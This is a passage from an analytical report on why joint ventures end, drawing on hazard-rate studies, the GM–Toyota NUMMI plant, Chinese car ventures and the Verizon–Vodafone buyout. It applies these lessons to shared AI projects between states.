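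A joint venture's risk of ending can change as it ages. In Kogut's 1988 study, as Konara and colleagues summarise it, instability peaked in the fifth and sixth years, and acquisitions occurred at a steadier rate than other endings. Instability would rise over the first few years if partners gradually learned to do without each other, but also if firms gave a new business several years before judging it.

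A later fall in the hazard is just as hard to interpret. If half of all ventures have a 2% risk of ending each year and the other half have a 20% risk, the average hazard starts at 11%. After ten years, most of the riskier ventures have ended and the average hazard among the survivors is about 4%, although no venture has become safer. A low rate of endings among old ventures is therefore weak evidence that trust grows with time.

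One kind of ending also rules out another, since a partner cannot liquidate a venture it has already sold. If buyouts end 5% of surviving ventures each year and liquidations end 3%, about 21% of the original ventures will have been liquidated after ten years. If buyouts became impossible and nothing else changed, that figure would rise to 26%, because more ventures would survive long enough to be liquidated. A researcher who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the ventures had become worse businesses.

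Joint ventures may last longer now than they did at the time of the early studies. Practitioners writing in Chief Executive put the median life of a joint venture at seven years in the 1990s and more than ten years now. If a venture were equally likely to end in each year of its life, its annual chance of ending would have fallen from about 9.4% to below 6.7%. These figures were written for executives and lack the controls of the academic studies, so they deserve less weight.

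### The comparison with wholly owned subsidiaries

Firms also close and sell businesses that they own alone. At invented but plausible yearly rates of 5% for wholly owned subsidiaries and 8% for joint ventures, 40% of the subsidiaries and 57% of the joint ventures would end within ten years. The difference is about 16 percentage points before rounding. At these rates, shared ownership could explain at most that difference, and most of the joint ventures that ended would have ended anyway.

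Even the 16 points might have another cause. Firms may choose joint ventures in riskier industries, or for activities that matter less to them, and those businesses would end sooner under any owner. Hennart and colleagues therefore compared Japanese stakes in joint ventures with Japanese stakes in wholly owned American subsidiaries, controlling for other influences on survival. They also separated sales from liquidations. Many joint-venture contracts let the partners sell their stakes to each other at set intervals, so one would expect more sales even if the ventures were sound.

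They found that the Japanese parents were more likely to give up stakes in joint ventures than in wholly owned businesses, but the whole difference came from sales. Liquidation was no more likely for joint ventures. A later study by Hennart and Zeng (2002), which Konara and colleagues summarise, found that Japanese-American joint ventures had shorter lives than ventures between two Japanese firms. Again, the difference appeared only in sales, in this case to one of the partners. Having a foreign partner seems to make it more likely that one side becomes the sole owner, but not that the business closes.

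*Joint Venture Performance Revisited* found comparable exit rates for the two forms of ownership, which conflicts with this picture. Its sample is nearly eighty times as large, but size alone does not resolve the conflict. Results from American manufacturing need not hold worldwide, especially if partners in some countries cannot legally buy each other out. Joint ventures may also look fragile when compared with newly built subsidiaries but not when compared with acquired ones. Li found that foreign firms' joint ventures and acquisitions in the United States both had higher exit rates than the subsidiaries they built from scratch.

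### Ending and failing

A joint venture can end because it has served its purpose. Asea Brown Boveri (ABB), a Swiss-Swedish engineering group, formed a power-generation venture with Westinghouse under a contract that gave ABB the right to buy the venture and Westinghouse the right to sell. Kogut described the arrangement as probably a gradual way for Westinghouse to leave the industry. Such a purchase would count as an ended venture, even though both companies had provided for it from the start. Kogut (1991) treated such purchases in general as exercising an option to expand.

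A venture may also end because it succeeded. A foreign parent that enters a country with a local partner may learn the market through the venture and then want full control. This learning makes the partnership less likely to last, though it may help the business. The partner who is bought out can still lose if the price reflects its weaker position.

The bargaining model helps to distinguish sales from liquidations. When one partner buys the other's share, the business and its joint value can survive, and the price divides that value between the partners. Liquidation is more likely to destroy whatever the partners could produce only together. The extra endings that Hennart and colleagues found were all sales, which is consistent with the idea that a shift in power usually leads to a settlement, even though the partnership ends. This evidence is not proof, because a record of a sale does not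 show whether the price was fair or what the venture lost when the other partner's staff left.

Research on performance does not show a simple link with survival either. Nielsen (2002), in *Why do international joint ventures fail?*, lists survival, share prices, market share, sales growth, and profit as a share of sales among the measures researchers have used for the effect of alliances on firms. Results were often positive but inconsistent. In *Joint Venture Performance Revisited*, joint ventures performed financially at least as well as the comparison group. In *Chief Executive*, practitioners report that two-thirds of the directors and executives they spoke to said their ventures at least met their targets, though these people were largely judging their own work. Survival can also be misleading, because a poor venture may last for years if neither partner can find a buyer.

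### Firms' retreat from shared ownership

The number of joint ventures in existence depends on how many new ones firms form as well as how often existing ones end. *The Costs of Shared Ownership* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2004) documented a marked decline in American companies' use of joint ventures abroad. Their working paper, *International Joint Ventures and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2002), draws on a compulsory government survey that covered about 20,000 foreign affiliates in its fullest years. Between 1982 and 1997, the share of affiliates that an American parent owned outright rose from 72.3% to 80.4%. The share in which the largest American parent held between 10% and 50% fell from 17.9% to 10.6%. From 1982 to 1989, more of these minority-owned affiliates left the survey than entered it.

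This happened partly because host governments dropped rules requiring local partners. But the share of affiliates that were partly owned also fell in the richest countries, from 24.4% to 15.5%, and Desai and colleagues found the same decline where restrictions had been minimal throughout. They attribute much of it to cheaper communication and transport, which made it profitable to spread production across several countries. A parent company that moves parts, technology and profits between partly owned affiliates has to argue with a partner over each transfer, which it can avoid by owning the affiliates outright.

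Some third factor might drive both trade within the firm and sole ownership, so the researchers studied how firms responded to two outside changes that favoured sole ownership: the relaxation of host-country rules and a 1986 American tax law that penalised joint ventures. Firms chose sole ownership more often, and parents and affiliates traded more with each other. In the published version, the researchers estimate that the growing importance of such internal transactions explains between one-fifth and three-fifths of the decline in joint ventures.

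In the bargaining model, full ownership became a better outside option, and many firms chose it when they set up new affiliates. This retreat from joint ventures would not appear in studies of dissolution, which cover only partnerships that were formed. It also suggests that sharing is least attractive where a parent company has valuable technology to transfer, which is a discouraging precedent for shared AI projects.

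### From companies to governments

The methods apply to projects between states with little change. Researchers still need a definition of an ending, a period of observation and a comparison with projects run by a single government, since governments cancel those too. The rates are much harder to carry over, because most of these samples consist of private industrial firms that could sell their shares and take a broken contract to court. A government that wants to leave a joint programme may find no one able or allowed to buy its place. If a dissatisfied partner cannot sell, the project might last longer than a business venture would, or end more destructively. Weaker enforcement also makes the commitment problem more serious. But governments usually have many other dealings with each other, and *The Stability of Joint Ventures* (Kogut, 1989) examined such reciprocal ties as a source of stability.

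Ventures with several partners are closer in form to a multinational project, but some studies find that more partners shorten a venture's life, and others find the reverse. Konara and colleagues report that Chung and Beamish (2012) found ventures with more partners less likely to end while their structure stayed the same, but more likely to end once it had changed. If the same were true of governments, the time to worry about a shared project ending would be when its members or their shares first changed.

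Counting state projects would not easily settle the question either, because there are so few of them. Of five projects followed for ten years, between two and three would end on average if the yearly hazard were 8%, and two if it were 5%. Chance alone could easily produce a larger difference.

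## General Motors and Toyota: joint ventures in which partners learn from each other

In 1984 General Motors (GM) and Toyota opened a jointly owned car plant in Fremont, California, called New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Each company hoped to learn things from the other that it could use in its own factories. NUMMI built cars for 25 years, much longer than we would expect if partners separate once they have learned enough. GM withdrew first, even though it learned much more slowly than Toyota.

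### What each company wanted

By the early 1980s GM had failed to develop a good small car of its own and was buying small cars from two Japanese firms, Isuzu and Suzuki. Toyota needed to build cars in the United States, because Japan had begun to limit its car exports and Congress was considering a law on local content. It was behind Honda and Nissan in doing so. Toyota's *Section 3. Local Production Starts in North America* recounts that talks with Ford failed in 1981 and that GM then proposed an alliance, but Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, reports that Toyota approached GM first.

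GM and Toyota each put in $100 million and agreed to limit the venture to 12 years from the start of production. They used a plant that GM had recently closed. Toyota designed the cars and ran the factory, while GM sold the main models. Some of Toyota's production staff were uneasy about revealing their methods, and some of its sales staff worried about supplying a leading model to a competitor.

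Toyota hired John Shook in late 1983 to help train NUMMI's American employees. According to Shook (2010), in *How to Change a Culture*, GM mainly wanted to make a small car profitably and put an idle plant back to work, and saw studying Toyota's methods as a lesser benefit. Toyota could have built a plant alone more quickly, but it wanted a partner to help it learn to operate in America. Shook was a Toyota insider writing after GM's bankruptcy, when GM's lack of interest in learning was an easy explanation for its failure. Adler, writing in 1992, put learning Toyota's production system first among GM's aims.

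### How learning changes bargaining power

The management scholar Gary Hamel studied nine international alliances to find out why some partners learned more than others. In *Competition for Competence and Inter-partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances* (1991), he attributed the difference to three factors. The first was whether a firm intended to acquire its partner's skills or was content to use them. The second was the partner's openness, which depends on the kind of skill as well as the partner's willingness to share it, since a visitor can copy a drawing more easily than the habits of a workforce. The third was the firm's own ability to absorb what it saw.

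Hamel argued that the partner who learns more gains bargaining power. He therefore doubted that an alliance's success should be judged by how long it lasts, since a firm may stay simply because it still depends on its partner.

Inkpen and Beamish extended the argument to explain why joint ventures become unstable. A foreign firm typically brings products and technology, while its local partner knows the country's customers, workers and officials. The foreign firm can learn much of this by doing business there, and can then demand more control, buy the partner out or set up on its own. Inkpen and Beamish concentrated on this kind of learning, but the local partner may also learn the foreign firm's technology. The foreign firm can protect its position by bringing in newer technology, as manufacturers did with host governments.

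At NUMMI, Toyota was the foreign partner and GM the local one. If the argument is right, the venture should have run into trouble once Toyota had learned to manage American workers and suppliers, whether or not GM had learned anything.

### Why partners race

In a learning race, partners try to absorb each other's skills, and the one who finishes first needs the other less. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria explained in *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances* (1998) why only some alliances turn into races. They distinguished private benefits, which a firm earns alone by applying what it has learned to its other businesses, from common benefits, which the partners earn by applying what both have learned to the alliance's own business. They argued that partners compete hardest when private benefits are high relative to common ones.

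Suppose each partner pays 10 a year to take part. A firm gets its private benefit as soon as it finishes learning, whether or not it stays, but the common benefit arrives only when both firms have finished. If one firm finishes three years before its partner, staying until the partner finishes would cost it another 30. It already has its private benefit, so it will stay only if the common benefit is worth more than 30.

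If each firm's private benefit is 80 and its common benefit is 20, the first to finish learning leaves and the other gets nothing. Two evenly matched firms each have a 50% chance of winning the 80. If one of them can raise its chance to 75% by spending an extra 15 on learning faster, the improvement is worth a quarter of 80, or 20, so it spends the money. But its partner has the same incentive, and when both spend the 15, their chances return to 50% and neither has gained anything. Each also has a reason to teach the other as slowly as it can.

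If the private benefit is instead 20 and the common benefit is 80, the first firm to finish stays, because 80 is more than the 30 it must pay. The slower firm can then finish too, and both collect the full 100. Every year that the slower firm saves is worth 10 to each firm, so the faster one has a reason to help.

In practice, the firm that finishes learning first may stay in the venture but do less. It has nothing more to gain privately by sending its best engineers, so it may move them to its own projects and keep only the parts of the partnership that cost little.

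In this example, however, a high ratio of private to common benefits threatens the venture only if the common benefit is too small to keep the firm that finishes first. If private benefits were 800 and common benefits were 80, the ratio would be 10 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, but the first firm to finish would still stay because 80 exceeds 30. The ratio matters more directly if a firm has few engineers and must choose between using them for joint work and for learning.

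Khanna and colleagues also linked private benefits to how much of a firm's business lies outside the alliance. GM had many other factories that could have used Toyota's methods, and Toyota was preparing to build its own in North America, so both had a lot to gain privately. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998) describes the resulting difficulty, in which a partner that shares freely risks being exploited by the other, but if both try to take more than they give, they develop less knowledge together.

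### What the two companies learned

GM's old Fremont plant had been among the worst in the company. When it closed in 1982, more than 700 grievances were unresolved, and about a quarter of its workers were absent on a typical day. NUMMI recruited 85% of its workers from the old plant and kept their union. According to Adler, NUMMI became the most productive car assembly plant in the United States within two years. Absenteeism averaged 2.5%, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years.

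This answered Toyota's main question, which was whether its system would work with American union labour. Toyota opened its own plant in Kentucky in 1988. Just Auto quotes Toyota's president, Fujio Cho, as saying at NUMMI's twentieth anniversary that the company would not have got where it was without the partnership. Toyota's later expansion in North America is consistent with his remark, though people tend to be generous on such occasions.

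GM had good access to Toyota's methods but had difficulty using them outside NUMMI. Every NUMMI supervisor spent at least two weeks at a Toyota plant in Japan, working alongside the person who did the same job there. One of Toyota's methods was a cord that workers could pull when they noticed a problem. The team leader came to help within the time allotted for the job, about a minute. The line stopped only if the two could not solve the problem before the car reached a fixed point. The cord is of little use in a factory that has no team leader close enough to respond.

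GM nevertheless began by installing such devices in its other plants. According to the website Psych Safety's summary of *Knowledge transfer and international joint ventures* (2008), a research note by the business scholar Andrew Inkpen, the devices failed because the plants lacked the team structure they required, and the first advisers to return from NUMMI were isolated. Lean Blog's *Steve Bera, Reflections On Working at NUMMI And #Lean, Part 1* recounts that Bera, one of the first 16 managers GM sent to the plant, left the company after two years because he doubted that he could be effective back inside it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches* reports that workers and managers elsewhere resisted changes that would have ended seniority rules and reserved parking for executives.

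GM therefore fell short mainly on the last of Hamel's three conditions, the capacity to absorb what it saw. But observers disagree about how badly it did. This American Life, an American radio programme, spent an hour in 2010 on NUMMI and why GM took so many years to apply its lessons. Inkpen (2005) was more favourable in *Learning through alliances*, finding that GM's quality and productivity had improved steadily relative to its main rivals over several decades, and that knowledge from NUMMI was a key factor. In a later note, he credits systematic methods of transfer, along with trial and error. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* also disputes the radio account, arguing that NUMMI did teach American managers Toyota's system, but at the expense of workers, whose jobs became more repetitive and stressful.

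GM most likely learned a good deal from Toyota, but over decades instead of years. Its bankruptcy in 2009 does not settle whether it learned. Lean Blog (2015) points out that GM's market share had fallen from 50% to just over 20% and that it had more retirees than active employees, a problem that better factories alone could not have solved.

### Why the venture outlasted the learning

The late 1980s would have been a natural time for Toyota to leave NUMMI, because it had shown that its methods worked in America, it had its own plant, and NUMMI's cars were selling badly. The venture cut its production schedule by 8%, another 8% and then 18% during 1987, or about 31% in total if each cut applied to the previous schedule. According to The Truth About Cars' *QOTD* (2019), the plant ran at about 59% of capacity in the late 1980s and had not recovered its investment by 1991.

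Toyota chose to expand NUMMI, its joint venture with GM. In April 1989 it announced an agreement with GM to build 100,000 pickup trucks there, which would require about $200 million of additional investment and create some 700 jobs (Toyota 1989). Toyota still benefited from having a working factory whose cost it shared with GM, and GM got cars to sell. These common benefits did not depend on either company having more to learn. It probably also helped that the expensive teaching was over, since NUMMI's own managers could now run the system.

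NUMMI's output peaked at 428,633 vehicles in 2006. In June 2009 GM, then in bankruptcy, announced that it would withdraw because the partners could not agree on a product for the plant. NUMMI was Toyota's only unionised plant in the United States, had higher costs than its others, and was far from its main American suppliers. Toyota decided not to continue alone and moved production to Texas and Mississippi. The last car left the line on 1 April 2010, after the plant had built nearly 8 million vehicles, according to Toyota's *On Completion of Production at NUMMI* (2010).

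In a learning race, the faster learner is expected to leave first and take its new skills with it. GM left NUMMI first, in financial distress, even though it was the slower learner. Learning still played a part, because Toyota now had other plants in North America and could close this one more easily. But Toyota had begun building in Kentucky two decades earlier, so learning does not explain why the venture ended in 2009. The fall in what the two companies could earn together explains the timing better.

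### Evidence from other ventures

One long-lived venture cannot refute the theory. Hamel's study of nine alliances supports it more directly, because he could follow how unequal learning changed the partners' relationships. But nine cases can show only that this happens, not how often it ends a venture.

In *Bargaining Power, Management Control, and Performance in United States–China Joint Ventures* (1994), Yan and Gray compared four manufacturing ventures between American and Chinese firms. They found that each partner's bargaining power affected how much control it had over management, which affected the venture's performance. Trust and shared goals also mattered in their account, so partners with the same division of power might work together well or badly. With only four ventures, they could trace these connections closely but could not measure their strength.

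Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999) tested a more alarming version of the theory in *'Trojan Horse' or 'Workhorse'?* In the 1980s some American writers warned that Japanese firms were using joint ventures to absorb their partners' skills before discarding them. If so, the Japanese partner should often have taken over the venture once it had learned what it needed. Hennart and his co-authors followed joint ventures between American and Japanese firms in the United States and found little support for this pattern. The firms may still have learned from each other, but learning seldom led to the predicted takeover.

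### Chinese car ventures

China is a larger test of how much firms learn from their partners. For decades it required foreign carmakers to produce through joint ventures with Chinese firms and capped the foreign share at 50%. The government hoped Chinese firms would acquire technology in exchange for market access. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) studied whether they did in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*.

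Foreign firms may have chosen the best Chinese carmakers as partners, which would make a simple comparison of carmakers with and without foreign partners misleading. The researchers therefore looked at what each car was relatively good at. BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works made cars that used little fuel. If the Chinese firms learned from these ventures, Brilliance's own models should have had relatively good engines, and First Auto Works' own models should have used relatively little fuel.

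The data in the paper's 2023 draft cover almost every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014. They include 23 joint ventures, 12 Chinese carmakers that belonged to one and also made their own cars, and 7 that had no foreign partner. When a venture's model scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did.

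Several checks suggest that this similarity came from learning. In ventures formed after 2000, the partners' strengths tended to differ at first and became similar only over time. The pattern also held when the factories were in different provinces, so proximity alone does not explain it. Formal sales of technology played almost no part, since only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the industry came from a joint venture. Movements of workers could explain up to 54% of the effect and shared suppliers up to 65%, which add up to more than 100% because the two channels overlap.

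The effect was small. In the published version, Bai and colleagues attribute 8.3% of the improvement in the affiliated Chinese models between 2001 and 2014 to learning through shared ownership. The other 91.7% may also owe something to foreign firms, because the comparison leaves out anything that all Chinese carmakers learned from having those firms in the country. Still, the result means that a Chinese carmaker could improve a great deal without a foreign partner of its own. A foreign firm that guarded its secrets inside a venture would have slowed its partner's progress only slightly.

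The draft also calls NUMMI a "famous fiasco" from which GM learned little. But it cites the radio programme for the full story, so it is not independent evidence against Inkpen's more favourable findings.

### When learning leads to new terms or a break

Until 2022, China limited foreign ownership of passenger-car ventures, so a foreign carmaker that had learned the market still could not buy out its partner. While that limit was in place, the Chinese ventures could not show whether learning drives partners apart.

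BMW took control at once, paying about €3.7 billion in February 2022 to raise its share of the Brilliance venture from 50% to 75%. Stellantis, the owner of Jeep, announced that it would also take 75% of its venture with the Chinese firm GAC, but GAC objected, and in July Stellantis said it would end the venture. Jeep's Chinese sales had already collapsed, so the partners had much less to divide than BMW and Brilliance did. GM and its partner SAIC kept their equal shares.

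Many foreign carmakers gained permission to own more of their joint ventures after their position had weakened. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers put Chinese brands' share of passenger-car sales at about 38% in 2020 and 65% in 2024. Foreign firms had learned how to operate in China, but their technology no longer gave them the same advantage, especially in electric cars. Bai and colleagues' data end in 2014, so they cannot show how much the joint ventures contributed to this change.

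The effect of learning therefore depends on what the learner can do with its new skill inside the venture as well as outside. In the first section's model, where the other partner could get 20 elsewhere, a partner that could get 85 alone would leave a venture worth 100. But if its new skill also raises the venture's value to 140, a surplus of 35 remains after each partner receives what it could get elsewhere, and the two can agree on new terms.

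They may still break up if they cannot change the terms. Splitting 140 equally gives each partner 70, but the learner can get 85 by leaving. A rule that fixes equal shares would therefore end a venture that both would gain from continuing, unless the other partner could compensate the learner another way. Learning can also change what a firm wants from an alliance. Reuer and Ariño found that firms were more likely to renegotiate a contract when a change in their own strategy affected the alliance, which suggests that many partners adjust to such changes without separating.

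Learning is most likely to end a venture when one partner contributed mainly by teaching and has nothing new to offer. NUMMI survived because GM still provided half the capital and a market for the cars after Toyota had learned what it wanted to learn. Similarly, a member of a shared AI project may stay after learning to train its own models if its partners supply compute that it cannot buy elsewhere.

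## Verizon Wireless: a joint venture as an option to buy or sell

Verizon Wireless, an American mobile phone company, kept running when its two owners parted, whereas NUMMI closed within a year of GM's decision to withdraw. In 2014 Verizon paid about $130 billion for the 45% stake held by its British partner, Vodafone. Some economists explain buyouts like this by treating a joint venture as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later decision such as buying out a partner.

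### How the partners shared the venture

In 1999 Bell Atlantic, later renamed Verizon, ran mobile networks mainly on the East Coast, while Vodafone's American networks were in the Southwest and on the West Coast. According to CNNMoney's *Vodafone-Bell Atlantic pact* (1999), Vodafone had outbid Bell Atlantic for the American operator AirTouch earlier that year, and Bell Atlantic had responded by dissolving an existing joint venture. But neither company could offer national coverage alone, and in April 2000 Bell Atlantic and Vodafone AirTouch (2000) announced that they had combined their American businesses.

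Bell Atlantic managed the new company and, after merging with the phone company GTE, owned 55% of it. Bell Atlantic also appointed four of the seven directors, according to Vodafone AirTouch's *Verizon Wireless*, written when the partners were planning to offer shares to the public. The offering would have given Vodafone's stake a market price, but the partners still owned the whole company in 2013.

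In set periods up to the summer of 2007, Vodafone could require the venture or Verizon to buy up to $20 billion of its stake at fair market value. It let these rights lapse. The Financial Times' *The nitty-gritty on Vodafone/Verizon* (2007) reported that Vodafone had considered a $160 billion bid for Verizon, the larger partner, though Vodafone said it had no plans to bid.

From 2005 until early 2012, the venture paid its owners little more than they needed to cover tax on its profits. According to Verizon's accounts, the minority owners in its group, of which Vodafone was by far the largest, earned about $22 billion from 2006 to 2009. The book value of their stakes grew by $16.4 billion over the same period, which suggests that roughly three-quarters of their profit stayed in the business. Verizon reported that this book value had reached $48.3 billion by the end of 2010.

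Withholding dividends puts pressure on a minority partner that wants cash, and Vodafone could not spend its share of the venture's profits. But if the venture used $10 billion of retained profit to repay debt, Vodafone's 45% stake would be worth $4.5 billion more, and Verizon would have to pay for that increase if it bought the stake. Verizon also went without its own 55% of any dividend.

### How they reached the price

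The partners had discussed a sale long before they agreed on one. Verizon told its shareholders in 2013 that talks had reached an advanced stage in 2004, when Vodafone was considering buying another American mobile operator. In 2011 the partners discussed merging the two parent companies. In January 2013 Verizon's chief executive, Lowell McAdam, flew to London and offered $95 billion for Vodafone's stake.

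| Date in 2013 | Proposal |
|---|---|
| January and March | Verizon offers $95 billion |
| 10 June | Verizon offers $120 billion |
| 19 June | Vodafone asks for $135 billion after tax |
| 17 July | Verizon offers $125.35 billion |
| 23 July | Vodafone asks for $135 billion |
| 31 July | Verizon makes a final offer of $130 billion |
| 2 August | Vodafone accepts the price |

The final price of $130 billion was exactly halfway between Verizon's offer of $120 billion and Vodafone's June demand, which Vodafone estimated would cost Verizon $140 billion in total. This is only weak evidence that bargainers divide a surplus equally, because experienced negotiators choose their early offers with the midpoint in mind.

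Verizon and Vodafone also haggled over the venture's undistributed profits. Verizon's offer of $125.35 billion included $1.35 billion for Vodafone's share of a planned dividend, and Vodafone asked for a further $560 million for each month until the sale closed. Verizon eventually agreed to pay $10 million a day, but only if the sale had not closed by 1 May 2014. Vodafone also wanted the venture to adopt a policy of regular dividends if the deal collapsed because Verizon's directors stopped recommending it. Verizon refused, so it would still control the dividends if the two companies remained partners.

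Although Verizon could withhold dividends, it could not make Vodafone sell, and Vodafone raised the price by 37% in about six months. The partners signed the agreement on 2 September 2013 and, according to Verizon's *2014 Form 10-K*, completed the deal on 21 February 2014.

It is hard to say who got the better deal. Verizon's bankers valued the stake at $131 billion to $182 billion based on forecasts of the venture's cash flow, but at $92 billion to $116 billion based on comparisons with other mobile companies. They considered Verizon Wireless much stronger than those companies, which favours the higher range. But they were also arranging Verizon's loan for the purchase, so they had a reason to find the price fair.

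### What a right to buy is worth

Suppose two firms each own half of a venture. In two years each half will be worth either 16 or 6, with equal probability. The contract gives one firm the right to buy its partner's half for 10. If the half is worth 16, the firm buys it and gains 6. If it is worth 6, the firm does nothing. The right is therefore worth 3 on average, ignoring interest. A firm that had promised to buy at 10 in either case would gain only 1 on average, because it would lose 4 if the half were worth 6.

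Greater uncertainty makes the right more valuable. If each half will be worth either 20 or 2, the average is still 11, but the right to buy at 10 is now worth 5. This is why a firm that could afford to enter a new market alone might still choose a shared stake, which limits its loss if the market does badly and lets it expand if the market does well. *Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning* (Chi and McGuire, 1996) adds that a firm with only a right to buy should prefer a small initial stake, since it can acquire the rest if the venture succeeds. A firm with only a right to sell at a fixed price should prefer a large stake, because the right protects all of it.

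The value of the right depends on how the contract sets the price. If the firm must pay the half's appraised value, it pays 16 for something worth 16 or 6 for something worth 6. It gains nothing either way, so the right is worth nothing as a bet on the venture's success. Vodafone's rights to sell were also priced at fair market value. They guaranteed it a buyer for part of its stake, which is useful to a minority owner that receives few dividends, but they did not protect it against a fall in the stake's value.

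### Why the partners must value the venture differently

A right to buy at 10 is worth 3 to the firm that holds it, but it costs the other partner 3, since in the good case that partner must sell its half, worth 16, for 10. The other partner would therefore want a payment of 3 for granting the right. Chi and McGuire conclude that if both partners are certain to agree on what the venture is worth, an option to buy or sell only moves money between them and creates no value for them together.

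The option creates value for both partners if one may come to value the venture more than the other does, for example because it works unusually well with that firm's other businesses. Suppose each partner's valuation of a half is equally likely to turn out to be 16 or 6, independently of the other's. The valuations will differ half the time, and the partner with the higher one can then buy the other's half for 11. The buyer gains 5 because the half is worth 16 to it, and the seller gains 5 because keeping its half would have been worth only 6. The possibility of a sale is therefore worth 2.5 to each partner when they form the venture.

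The price must also leave the buyer part of the gain. If the contract set it at the buyer's valuation of 16, the seller would take the whole gain of 10 and the right to buy would again be worth nothing. Chi (2000), in *Option to acquire or divest a joint venture*, compared prices the partners fix in the original contract with prices they negotiate at the time of sale, and showed that the option's value and each partner's return depend on how the partners structure the option.

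Verizon had several reasons to value the stake more highly than Vodafone did. It said the purchase would immediately raise its earnings per share by about 10%. It also expected to combine mobile services with its fixed-line business and eliminate duplicate staff and systems, which Vodafone could not do with three of the seven directors. But Verizon already ran the venture, so it may have been able to make some of these savings without a buyout.

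### Growth as a trigger

Kogut tested the options view on his sample of 92 American manufacturing ventures in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991). He reasoned that firms form joint ventures partly so they can expand later, and that they would buy out their partners when they saw from the market that the venture had become more valuable. He therefore estimated how unexpected changes in the market for a venture's product affected the hazard of acquisition.

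Unexpected growth made an acquisition more likely, while an unexpected shortfall in sales did not affect the likelihood of dissolution. Kogut considered this asymmetry strong support for his view. A firm with a right to expand should use it when growth is unexpectedly strong. When sales fall short, it has no reason to act at once, because it has already paid for its stake and the market may recover.

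The result has other possible explanations. Growing businesses need capital, and a partner that cannot provide its share may have to sell. Banks also lend more readily for acquisitions in a growing industry. The study's sample of 92 ventures may also be too small to detect a real effect of bad news, especially if partners who wanted to leave a shrinking market could not find a buyer.

Later research supports parts of the theory. Konara and colleagues argue that when political and economic risk in the host country falls, a firm becomes more likely to buy out a venture and less likely to sell its stake, as one would expect if firms wait for uncertainty to fall before expanding. Kumar (2005), in *The value from acquiring and divesting a joint venture*, found that parent firms created significant value when they sold ventures to concentrate on other products, but did not find the same general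 gain when firms bought ventures to grow. That would make sense if the sellers of successful ventures knew the ventures' value and priced them accordingly.

*What Makes and What Does Not Make a Real Option* identifies a limit to options theory. A firm can learn about exchange rates by waiting, but it may have to invest in a technology to learn whether it works. In a sample of 6,472 ventures between Chinese and foreign firms, the theory helped to explain ownership shares only where investors had to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Much of the uncertainty about advanced AI requires investment to resolve, since developers find out what a larger model can do by training it. A member that takes a small stake and waits still depends on somebody else to pay for that training.

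Verizon Wireless fits Kogut's account only loosely. Its reported annual revenue grew from $17.4 billion in 2001 to more than $80 billion by 2013. The buyout followed this growth, but Verizon had been interested in the stake since at least 2004. Growth also made the purchase harder to finance. Verizon sold $49 billion of bonds to help pay for it, and its directors cited the favourable terms on which it could borrow. Cheap debt may explain the timing just as well as growth does.

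### Options in the contract

A call option is the right to buy a partner's stake, and a put option is the right to sell one's own. Many partners have neither and negotiate when one of them wants to leave, as Verizon and Vodafone did in 2013. *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements*, for which the consultancy Ankura examined the exit terms of 81 ventures, reports that most joint ventures end with one partner buying out the others. It gives the example of Yandex, a Russian internet company, which obtained a $2 billion call option on Uber's stake in their ride-hailing venture. Other contracts contain a shoot-out clause, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price.

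Reuer and Tong (2005), in *Real Options in International Joint Ventures*, treated the foreign partner as the holder of the call option. But either partner can hold it, and *The assignment of call option rights between partners in international joint ventures* examined which one gets it. The option tended to go to the firm that had more experience of international joint ventures and whose own business complemented the venture more closely. The finding on complementarity agrees with Chi and McGuire's argument, since the better a venture fits a firm's other operations, the more likely that firm is to end up valuing it more than its partner does. Firms also treated a call option and a larger initial stake as substitutes.

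### Options on a fast-growing technology

On this theory, success can end a partnership as easily as failure. If a shared AI project did much better than its members expected, one of them might well want to own all of it. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI raises the same possibility. The other members would not necessarily lose from a buyout. Vodafone sold its stake in Verizon Wireless, a thriving business, for $130 billion, and the network's customers kept their service.

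Rapid growth, however, makes both ways of setting a price less reliable. Suppose the contract lets one member buy the other's half for 10, and that half becomes worth 160. The other member would lose 150 by honouring the contract. A court might hold a company to such a bargain, but a government could refuse and would have a strong reason to. A fixed-price option therefore becomes less credible as it becomes more valuable.

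An appraised price avoids this problem, but both sides must accept the appraisal. Verizon's bankers had years of accounts to work from, and their estimates still ranged from $92 billion to $182 billion. An AI system that nobody has yet sold would be much harder to value.

A partner may also not need to buy out the others to get what it wants. Chi and McGuire warn that a firm with an option to acquire know-how can withdraw without paying properly for what it has already learned. They expect such options to work best when the assets are mainly physical. In an AI project, a member would have to buy out its partners to gain sole control of a shared data centre. But if it already had a copy of the model weights, it could leave with the most valuable asset without buying them out.

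### When a state cannot sell its stake

A state that wants to leave a security project may be able to sell its stake only to the largest member, because the other members may not let an outsider see the technology. Security concerns do not always prevent foreign ownership, however. When the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, approved the creation of Verizon Wireless in 2000, it attached an agreement involving the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the FBI. But Verizon Wireless was a civilian network controlled by its American partner, and the foreign partner, Vodafone, came from an allied country.

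A government may also want something besides money from its stake. In the earlier example, the buyer valued a half at 16 and the seller valued it at 6, so they could agree on 11. Now suppose the seller is a state that also values assured access to the technology at 12 and would lose that access by selling. It will not accept less than 18 and the buyer will not pay more than 16, so there is no sale, even though the buyer would make more money from the half than the seller does.

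The buyer could offer to keep supplying the technology after the sale. If the seller trusted that promise, it would need only a little more than 6 to agree. But once the buyer owned the whole project, it could cut off access or charge more for it, and the seller would have given up the stake that protected it. This commitment problem can prevent a buyout that would benefit both sides.

States could still write options over things other than ownership. A member might have the right to take a larger share of the project's computing time if it paid more, or to withdraw and recover part of its contribution under a formula agreed at the start. These rights would let members adjust as their needs diverged without anyone selling a stake. But a member that wanted full control still couldn't buy it. If it had grown strong enough, its remaining choice would be to build its own system.

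## CFM International: partners who depend on each other equally

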